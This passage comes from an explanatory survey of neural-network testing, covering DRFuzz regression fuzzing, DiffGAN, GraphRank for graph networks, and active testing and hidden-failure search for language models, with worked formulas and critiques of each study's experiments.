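Always using the top rule would risk missing faults that only other rules can reveal. DRFuzz chooses rules with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard way of sampling good options more often without excluding poor ones. It proposes a random rule to replace the current one. If the current rule has rank $k_a$ and the proposed rule has rank $k_b$, the usual rank-based form of the algorithm accepts the proposal with probability

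$$\min\left(1,\ (1-p)^{k_b-k_a}\right)$$

where $p$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The algorithm always accepts a better-ranked rule. With $p = 0.2$, it would accept a move from rank 3 to rank 8 with probability $0.8^5$, or about 0.33.

If the rewards stayed the same for a long time, the top rule would account for about 21% of the alterations and the bottom rule for 0.7%. Choosing rules uniformly at random would give each rule 6.25%.

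### Choosing a seed

Once DRFuzz has found that the new version misreads copies of A as "9" and "7", further copies of A will often produce the same errors. DRFuzz therefore lowers a seed's chance of being chosen again after each use.

Suppose the maximum number of mutations is 10, and the probability falls from 1 to 0.05 over that range. For a first-generation seed that DRFuzz has already chosen $n$ times, exponential decay gives

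$$P = 1 \times \left(\frac{0.05}{1}\right)^{n/10}$$

After a seed has been chosen twice, its selection probability is $0.05^{0.2}$, or about 0.55. After five choices it is 0.22, and after ten it reaches 0.05. This decline favors unused seeds but still allows old ones to be chosen, since they might produce something new.

DRFuzz also organises its seeds as trees. In the example, A is the root, B is a branch, and images made from B are smaller branches. DRFuzz trims these trees to keep the number of seeds manageable during a long run.

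### How many regression faults did DRFuzz find?

Hanmo You and colleagues tested DRFuzz on four pairs of dataset and network, using MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They covered four kinds of update: training on additional data, training on adversarial images, repairing a network's errors, and pruning, which removes weights to make a network smaller. Each run lasted 24 hours.

They also tested versions of DRFuzz that each lacked one component. The table gives the average number of regression faults. The figures for the incomplete versions are estimates, calculated by applying the published percentage changes to DRFuzz's overall average.

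| Tool | Regression faults | Compared with full DRFuzz |
|---|---|---|
| DRFuzz without the GAN filter | about 20,150 | +27.8% |
| DRFuzz | 15,763 | – |
| DRFuzz with random mutation rules | about 13,700 | −13.1% |
| DRFuzz without seed maintenance | about 6,800 | −56.8% |
| DeepHunter | 2,468 | −84.3% |
| DiffChaser | 1,235 | −92.2% |

DRFuzz found a new fault every 5.5 seconds on average, compared with 35 seconds for DeepHunter and 70 for DiffChaser. The other rows show that little of this lead comes from its method for choosing mutation rules.

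Even when DRFuzz chose mutation rules at random, it found more than five times as many faults as DeepHunter. If this version kept finding faults at the same rate, it would match the full version's 24-hour total in less than four extra hours. A team building its own regression fuzzer could reasonably start with random rule selection and add the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm later.

Seed maintenance matters far more. This contrasts with DeepHunter, where favouring less-used seeds found only 3% more errors than picking them at random. One likely reason is that the DeepHunter experiment counted every error-revealing image, while DRFuzz counts each wrong class only once per starting image. Continuing to mutate an exhausted seed, one that yields no new wrong classes, therefore lowers DRFuzz's count more. The DeepHunter experiment was also much shorter, so its seeds had less time to become exhausted.

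These figures don't show what random fuzzing would find. A useful baseline would choose seeds and rules at random, run both versions on every altered image, and count faults as DRFuzz does. Comparing DRFuzz with this baseline would show how much of the benefit comes from guiding the search and how much from checking both versions.

### Is the GAN filter worth its cost?

With the filter, DRFuzz finds fewer faults, but raters judged 86% of its images natural, compared with 57.5% without it.

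If these shares apply to all the reported faults, the full version found about 13,600 faults with natural images, and the version without the filter found about 11,600. The filter therefore seems worthwhile even for a team that wants as many usable faults as possible, and it also saves the team from sorting through thousands of unnatural images.

The estimate depends heavily on ratings by the paper's own authors, who may have had a good idea of what each version was likely to produce or have become used to altered images. Independent raters who didn't know which version had made each image would provide better evidence.

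### Does the label really stay the same?

DRFuzz assumes that every altered image keeps the label of its starting image. This assumption is safer for some alterations than for others. A darkened photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but blurring a scan could erase a small tumour.

If altering an input changes its true label, DRFuzz can record a correct prediction as a regression fault. Suppose an alteration closes the gap at the top of a handwritten 4, so that people would now read it as a 9. If the old version still predicts "4" and the new one predicts "9", the new version is right, but DRFuzz would record a regression fault because it still uses the original label, "4".

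The GAN filter can't reliably catch alterations that change an image's correct label. Its discriminator checks whether an image looks real, so it can accept a natural-looking 9 that began as a 4. Such label changes may also be more common among recorded faults than among altered images in general, because two versions are especially likely to disagree when an image is ambiguous.

A tester can estimate what share of the recorded faults are false alarms by labelling a random sample of them. If 30 out of 200 have the wrong label, the share is about 15%, with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. For a hospital, 200 extra diagnoses are expensive, but far cheaper than checking all 15,763 images.

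### What the number of faults means

Many of the 15,763 faults found in the average run may reveal the same weakness, so they can't be counted as separate defects introduced by the updates. Each starting image can produce at most nine faults, one for each wrong class, which means the average run must have used at least 1,752 starting images. If the new version misreads darkened 4s as 9s, darkened copies of 500 different 4s count as 500 faults.

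The count can also be too low. Blurring an image and rotating it might each make the new version misread it as a 9, for different reasons, but DRFuzz would record only one fault. The measure helps discourage duplicates, but it isn't useful for counting causes.

The maximum number of faults DRFuzz can report also depends on the number of classes. Suppose the hospital has 300 labelled scans and the prior version classifies 264 of them correctly. If the only classes are "tumour" and "no tumour", each scan has only one wrong class, so DRFuzz can report at most 264 faults, however long it runs. With the same number of seeds, a ten-class network could have up to 2,376 faults, because each seed has nine wrong classes.

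A large count doesn't show that an update was harmful either, because the same search method might find as many altered images that the update repaired. Running DRFuzz again with the two versions swapped would give a rough comparison, as long as both runs started from images that both versions classify correctly. The totals still wouldn't show how often such images occur in practice, so the hospital would need a random sample of its ordinary scans to decide whether the update makes the network more accurate overall.

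### Was the comparison fair?

DRFuzz beat DeepHunter and DiffChaser at a task they weren't designed for. DeepHunter keeps images that activate a network in new ways, whether or not the two versions classify them differently. DiffChaser looks for disagreements between the versions, whichever version is wrong, and stops working on an image once it finds one, so it doesn't look for a second or third wrong class. The comparison still shows that testers shouldn't expect these tools to work well for regression testing without changes.

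The comparison also seems to have put DeepHunter at a disadvantage by running it with k-multisection coverage. In DeepHunter's own experiment on MNIST, it found the fewest errors with that measure out of five, and 1.9 times as many with basic neuron coverage. If the same ratio applied here, DeepHunter would have found about 4,600 regression faults, and DRFuzz would still have found more than three times as many.

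Fuzzing depends on random choices, but the experiments were repeated little. This is understandable, since running three tools for 24 hours on 16 combinations just once takes 48 days of computing. Chance is unlikely to explain a lead of six to one over DeepHunter, but it could matter more for the 13.1% loss with random rules. That result needs repeated runs before anyone treats it as precise.

All four datasets contain small images, so the results don't show whether a 24-hour run would be enough for larger ones, such as full-sized medical scans. Searching for alterations of a full-sized scan is much harder than for a 28-by-28-pixel digit, and running two large networks on every altered copy would take longer. A GAN that can judge whether a scan looks realistic would also need many suitable training scans.

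### Using the faults for retraining

A team that trains its own network can add the generated images to its training data. *DLFuzz* reports that doing this with its adversarial inputs steadily improved accuracy. Inputs that reveal regression faults are also well suited to retraining, because each one has an expected answer and the prior version got it right.

A fair test of such a repair has to keep all copies of one starting image in the same set, either training or test. In the earlier example, D and E are both copies of the same rotated 4. If the team trains on D and tests on E, a correct answer may show only that the network has learned to recognise that particular 4.

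The team should also check the repaired network on ordinary data. Retraining is another update, so it can fix the generated faults but cause errors on inputs the network used to get right. Running the fuzzer again with the repaired network as the new version would help find those errors, but retesting only the old faults would not.

### Later work on fuzzing and comparison

*AdapFuzzer* (Dan, Admodisastro and colleagues, 2026) aims to improve both how a fuzzer chooses seeds and how it alters them. The tool picks seeds with different internal features, generates alterations with a GAN instead of a fixed list of rules, and uses feedback from earlier tests to adjust both choices. The paper reports that the tool reaches higher coverage and finds more errors than other fuzzers, but it tests one network at a time. Using it for regression testing would also require checking that the prior version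 gets the same input right.

DiffGAN, a direct alternative to DRFuzz, looks for images on which two networks disagree. It generates new images rather than altering existing ones one at a time. Aghababaeyan and colleagues train a GAN on the available test images and on rotated, shifted and otherwise altered copies of them. The GAN's generator turns a list of 100 numbers into an image, and DiffGAN searches for lists that produce images the two networks disagree on.

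The search uses NSGA-II, the genetic algorithm in DeepGD, to find varied images for which the two networks' output probabilities differ widely. An image's difference score is the distance between the two outputs, plus a bonus of 1 if the networks predict different classes. For example, if the outputs are (0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40) and (0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.05), the distance is 0.36 and the predicted classes differ, so the score is 1.36. Without the bonus, an image on which the networks agree could score higher than one on which they disagree, just because one network is much more confident.

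After the search, DiffGAN removes images that the discriminator classifies as unrealistic and images that score below 40% on a standard measure of similarity to the closest real image. The researchers chose this limit after checking 1,000 generated images by hand.

In tests on eight pairs of networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, DiffGAN found about four times as many images on which the networks disagreed as DRFuzz did in the same time. Its images were also more varied and more often valid. These results are evidence against DRFuzz's approach of starting from individual seeds, since a generator can produce images that aren't simple alterations of existing ones.

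But the experiment compared networks that differed in their design, training data, optimiser or training settings, rather than one network before and after an update. The accuracies in each pair were 0.24 to 3.68 percentage points apart. The researchers also changed DRFuzz's code so that it kept every disagreement, including those in which neither network was known to be right. DRFuzz chooses seeds and rules to find regression faults, so it may have lost some of its advantage. A comparison on the original four kinds of update, with both tools counting only regression faults, would be more informative.

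DiffGAN's images also don't inherit labels. When it generates an image that one version calls a 4 and the other a 9, someone has to decide which is right. That may take a second for a digit, but an artificial scan belongs to no patient, so no biopsy or later diagnosis can settle a difficult case. For a hospital with a few hundred diagnosed scans, altering those scans gives more trustworthy labels, even if it explores fewer possibilities.

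## Do these methods carry over to language models and other systems?

Most of the methods described so far were designed for classifiers. They assume that the network chooses from a fixed list of classes, that its probabilities give some indication of when it is wrong, that each input has one right answer, and that errors on different inputs are unrelated. Other systems violate at least one of these assumptions.

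| System | What breaks |
|---|---|
| Graph network | Inputs are linked, so errors tend to occur together |
| Object detector | One image needs several answers, and a missed object has no probability |
| Network that outputs a number | There are no classes, and an answer can be slightly or badly wrong |
| Language model writing free text | There is no list of possible answers, and many different answers can be right |

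### Linked inputs

A graph neural network classifies linked items, such as research papers that cite one another. To predict a paper's field, it combines the paper's features with those of its neighbours, so misleading information about one paper can affect the predictions for others. *Toward Efficient Testing of Graph Neural Networks via Test Input Prioritization* shows that misclassified items tend to have more misclassified neighbours than correctly classified items do, a pattern that an uncertainty score for a single item doesn't capture.

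The paper's method, GraphRank, therefore averages each score over an item and its neighbours. If item $i$ has score $z_i$ and a set $N(i)$ of $d_i$ neighbours, the averaged score is

$$\bar z_i = \frac{1}{d_i+1}\Big(z_i + \sum_{j \in N(i)} z_j\Big)$$

Suppose a paper has a Gini score of only 0.1, but its three neighbours score 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. The average of all four scores is 0.45, which is a reason to check the paper. GraphRank also keeps the original score, because some misclassified items have neighbours that are mostly classified correctly.

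GraphRank does this for several kinds of information, including uncertainty scores, the number of links, and the predictions of a simple network that sees only an item's own features. A second model learns from labelled items how to combine this information into a chance of error. GraphRank divides the labelling budget across ten rounds and retrains this model after each one with the new labels.

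The table shows test relative coverage, averaged over budgets up to the number of errors and over four networks per dataset. NodeRank is an earlier method that alters both the graph and the network and checks which predictions change.

| Dataset | Random choice | DeepGini | NodeRank | GraphRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon products | 23.6% | 66.2% | 72.1% | 77.0% |
| Reddit posts | 5.2% | 59.1% | 62.4% | 63.9% |
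| Flickr images | 48.8% | 60.1% | 63.6% | 66.5% |

GraphRank beat NodeRank on 11 of the 12 networks, but the difference is not significant in the paper's test (p = 0.40). That test treats the two methods' scores as separate groups even though both methods ran on the same networks, so the large differences between datasets hide GraphRank's fairly consistent lead.

Averaging over neighbours seems to contribute little to that lead. Without the averaging or the ten rounds, GraphRank's mean score was 62.9%. Adding the averaging raised it to 63.7%, and adding the rounds raised it to 69.1%. Without the rounds, GraphRank would have scored below NodeRank's mean of 66.1%. Learning from labels as they arrive isn't specific to graphs, so it could also be tried on images with methods that learn a ranking.

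Like TestRank, GraphRank needs extra labels before it selects anything. The researchers suggest taking these from the team's existing validation set. GraphRank could also find the same fault repeatedly, because linked errors may share a cause. The published scores wouldn't show this because they count every misprediction.

### Detectors and numeric outputs

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in an image and gives the box a class and a probability. Suppose a detector in a car draws ten correct boxes and misses a child. The tester first has to decide whether the image counts as one error or as a mostly correct result. An uncertainty score could flag a doubtful box, but the child has no box and therefore no score. A second detector might expose the omission if it finds the child.

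Hu and colleagues' survey found very little work outside classification. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* cites one exception, a 2024 technique called MetaAT for evaluating object detectors and networks that label regions of an image. MetaAT is designed to estimate performance with few labels, not to find as many missed objects as possible.

For a network that outputs a number, such as a steering angle, there are no class probabilities from which to calculate a Gini score. Active testing can still work, because its weights can average any measure of loss. If a second model expects the true answer to have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected squared error of the network's prediction $f$ is

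$$(f-\mu)^2 + \sigma^2$$

Suppose the network predicts an angle of 5 degrees for two images, and the second model has a standard deviation of 1 degree for both. If its mean prediction is 2 degrees for the first image and 5 for the second, the expected squared errors are 10 and 1, so active testing is ten times as likely to pick the first. A tester looking for errors could decide how many degrees count as an error, then label the images with the largest expected squared errors first. *DeepSample* included two networks that predict numbers, but it too focused mainly on estimating performance.

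### Measuring uncertainty over free text

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. The product is a poor guide to errors because it depends heavily on the answer's length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 20 tokens has a probability of about 0.12, and one of 100 tokens about 0.00003.

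Averaging over the tokens removes most of the effect of length, but the choice of average matters. *AcTracer* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) examined the open language model Llama-2's answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. The first token's probability was below 0.006 for every question, so it was hardly any use for telling the questions apart. The average over all tokens was 0.732 and varied much more.

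Token probabilities also mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are the same answer, but the model divides its probability between them. Semantic entropy avoids this by sampling several answers and grouping those with the same meaning. If $P(c)$ is the probability of group $c$, estimated in the simplest case by its share of the answers, the score is

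$$-\sum_c P(c)\log P(c)$$

Suppose a hospital asks a language model ten times which drug a patient's notes list as an allergy. If six answers name penicillin and four name aspirin, the semantic entropy is 0.67. If all ten name penicillin, even in different words, it is zero.

Ten answers that agree on the wrong drug also score zero, so semantic entropy can miss confident errors just as the Gini score does. It is also harder to interpret when a request has many good answers. If the hospital asks for a letter to a patient, the model could write ten acceptable letters with different contents.

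*Generative Active Testing* (2026) tries to restore a fixed list of classes by rewriting a question and a candidate answer as a statement, then asking a model whether the statement is true or false. The tester can then score the model's uncertainty between these two classes. This may work well for factual questions, but a statement such as "This is a good letter" is much harder to classify as true or false.

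### Searching for hidden failures

Language models are also harder to test because the same prompt can get a safe reply on one run and an unsafe reply on the next. If each reply fails with probability $p$, the probability of seeing no failure in $n$ replies is $(1-p)^n$. At a 2% failure rate, five replies would all look fine about 90% of the time, and it would take about 150 replies to reduce that to 5%.

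*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) tested whether a ranking could show which prompts deserve more runs. The researchers gave 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, to two small open models and collected five replies per prompt. From these results, a separate model used the prompts' wording and meaning to learn which kinds of prompt tend to produce unsafe replies. It then ranked the prompts that had not yet produced a failure, and the researchers compared the ranking with the results of 150 new replies per prompt.

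| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with no failure in five replies | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Share that failed in 150 new replies | 16.0% | 3.8% |
| Share that failed among the top-ranked tenth | 40.8% | 7.1% |
| Gain over random choice | 2.54 times | 1.87 times |
| Highest possible gain | 6.2 times | 10 times |

A much simpler ranking, which starts with the prompts most similar to those that had already failed, did nearly as well, with gains of 2.40 and 1.68 times. A team could reasonably try this first, since it needs no trained ranking model.

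These gains save computing time rather than human labeling, because an automatic judge classified the replies as safe or unsafe. One of the researchers checked 200 replies and disagreed with the judge on 20% of them. About 19% of the replies flagged as unsafe were acceptable by the researcher's standard. These errors matter more when the judge rates 150 replies to each prompt. If it wrongly flags one safe reply in 1,000, a prompt that never fails still has a 14% chance of counting as a hidden failure. Someone should read the flagged replies before using the list.

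Many failing prompts may also have the same cause. *ProbeLLM* (2026) therefore uses the results of earlier tests to choose each new one, and aims to find recurring patterns of failure rather than as many individual failures as possible.

### Estimating a language model's score

More of the work on language models tries to estimate an average score from a small number of graded answers. *AcTracer* records a middle layer's activity just before the model starts its answer, and groups the prompts into clusters of equal size. It labels two prompts from each cluster, then takes each further prompt from the cluster with the highest value of

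$$\frac{w_k}{T_k}\left(\sigma_k + \frac{2\beta}{\sqrt{T_k}}\right)$$

Here $w_k$ is the cluster's size, $T_k$ is the number of labels it already has, $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of its results so far, and $\beta$ is a constant. The formula favours clusters with varied results or few labels. Within a cluster, AcTracer picks prompts whose token probabilities, taken together, resemble those of the whole cluster.

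In tests on general knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness and programming, AcTracer had the lowest error in 26 of 32 combinations of model and task. PACE, which was designed for classifiers, had seven times AcTracer's error on 164 programming problems. But none of the five competing methods was simple random sampling, so the comparison doesn't show how many labels AcTracer saves. The choice of layer also mattered, as it did for CES and PACE on image classifiers. Using the last layer instead of the middle one raised AcTracer's error by about 22% on average.

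*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* compares its method with random sampling. The method uses a language model as the surrogate, the second model that guides the choice of inputs. The surrogate's prompt contains a few labelled examples, and it needs no further training. It can be much smaller than the model under test. For example, a version of Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters worked well for testing one with 70 billion.

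Across four text-classification tasks, the median reduction in squared error was 32%. The squared error of a random sample is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so this reduction is equivalent to needing about a third fewer labels for the same error. However, the experiments estimated average logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises confident errors, so the saving may differ for plain accuracy. Each task also had a fixed set of possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative".

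In one case the method did poorly because of wrong labels. The larger Llama-2 model was both surrogate and target on a set of film reviews, and 75% of the 45 reviews with the highest losses had incorrect labels. The surrogate probably predicted low losses for these reviews, which gave them little chance of selection. When active testing did select one, its large loss got a large weight. Removing the reviews with high losses solved the problem, but this isn't possible when the labels haven't been collected yet, as with new diagnoses at a hospital.

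In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried the same weights on generated answers, first with token-level entropy and then with semantic entropy. Neither version beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks. They argue that questions are too often easy for the surrogate but not for the target, which gives some answers enormous weights.

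Their solution is stratified sampling. The surrogate answers every question ten times. Questions with zero semantic entropy form one group, and the rest form four groups of equal size. For group $h$, with $N_h$ questions, the number of labels is proportional to

$$N_h\left(\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)} + 0.75\right)$$

where $p_h$ is the average share of the surrogate's ten answers that agree with its most common one. The square root can't exceed 0.5, so the bracket only ranges from 0.75 to 1.25. The most uncertain group therefore gets at most 1.67 times as many labels per question as a group in which the surrogate always agrees with itself. This is a cautious rule, which limits the damage when the surrogate is a poor guide.

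The table shows how many labels each method needed for the same squared error.

| Benchmark | Surrogate and target | Random sampling | Stratified method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux, academic questions | Qwen-3.5 4B and 9B | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, harder academic questions | Qwen-3.5 2B and 4B | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | GPT-5.4 Nano and GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
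| MMBench, questions about images | Qwen-3-VL 2B and 4B | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

The average saving is 22.9%, which is useful when experts have to grade each answer but far smaller than the gains that error-finding methods achieve over random choice. In the GPT-5.4 test, the method saved eight labels. If the model answered 90% of the questions correctly, the standard error would still be about five percentage points with either sample. Small differences between versions of the method are also uncertain. In one experiment with 100 labels, the method appeared to beat an allocation that used the true variation within each group. This was most likely due to chance, because that allocation should be the best possible.

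A program can check the answers in all four benchmarks against a key. Liu and colleagues leave open-ended writing for future work because errors in grading could hide errors in the estimate.

Choosing a smaller benchmark to save computing time is a separate task, since the labels already exist. One large evaluation of 30 language models took almost 20,000 GPU hours. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* also tested its method for this purpose, using the known labels to favour questions that the surrogate answered poorly. The method beat random selection on three of four datasets and roughly matched it on the fourth.

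### When a language model changes

The definition of a regression fault in *RiskBlend* suits a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input. If two versions of a language model each answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and the tester runs each version once, there is a 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, chance that the prior version will be right and the new one wrong. This would count as a regression fault even though both versions are equally accurate on that question.

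A regression is better defined as a fall in the chance of a correct answer, which the tester can estimate by asking each version the same question several times. The tester can decide which questions to label first by comparing the meanings of the two versions' answers. If the prior version's answers are penicillin nine times and aspirin once, and the new version's are penicillin four times and aspirin six times, half of the probability has moved. This is RiskBlend's prediction shift applied to answers grouped by meaning. It ignores changes in wording, and the tester needs a label only to tell whether the shift was an improvement.

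This approach seems promising, but RiskBlend's experiments did not include language models. Liu and colleagues mention testing successive releases as one reason to evaluate models with fewer resources, but they estimated the score of one model at a time. Neither study measured how often an update turns a language model's right answers into wrong ones. Yan and colleagues found rates of roughly 4% to 8% for image classifiers, but these cannot be assumed to hold for language models, which differ in training and outputs.

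### Frontier models and agents

Most of the models in these experiments were small. Only GPT-5.4 was near the frontier when its study appeared, and its published saving comes from a single benchmark of 198 questions. A stronger model makes fewer errors on ordinary questions, so random selection finds fewer of them and a good ranking could in principle help more. But different questions may be difficult for a surrogate much weaker than the target, and its uncertainty may then be a poor guide to the target's errors.

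Agents, which use a language model to carry out a task over many steps, are harder still to test. If an agent takes 50 independent steps, each with a 99% chance of being right, and one wrong step ruins the task, about 39% of runs fail. Real steps aren't independent, because each action changes what the agent sees next, and the agent may notice and correct a mistake. None of these language-model experiments tested agents, so their gains may not carry over to them. A tester would need one score for a whole run, and averaging uncertainty over 50 steps could hide the one step that caused the failure.
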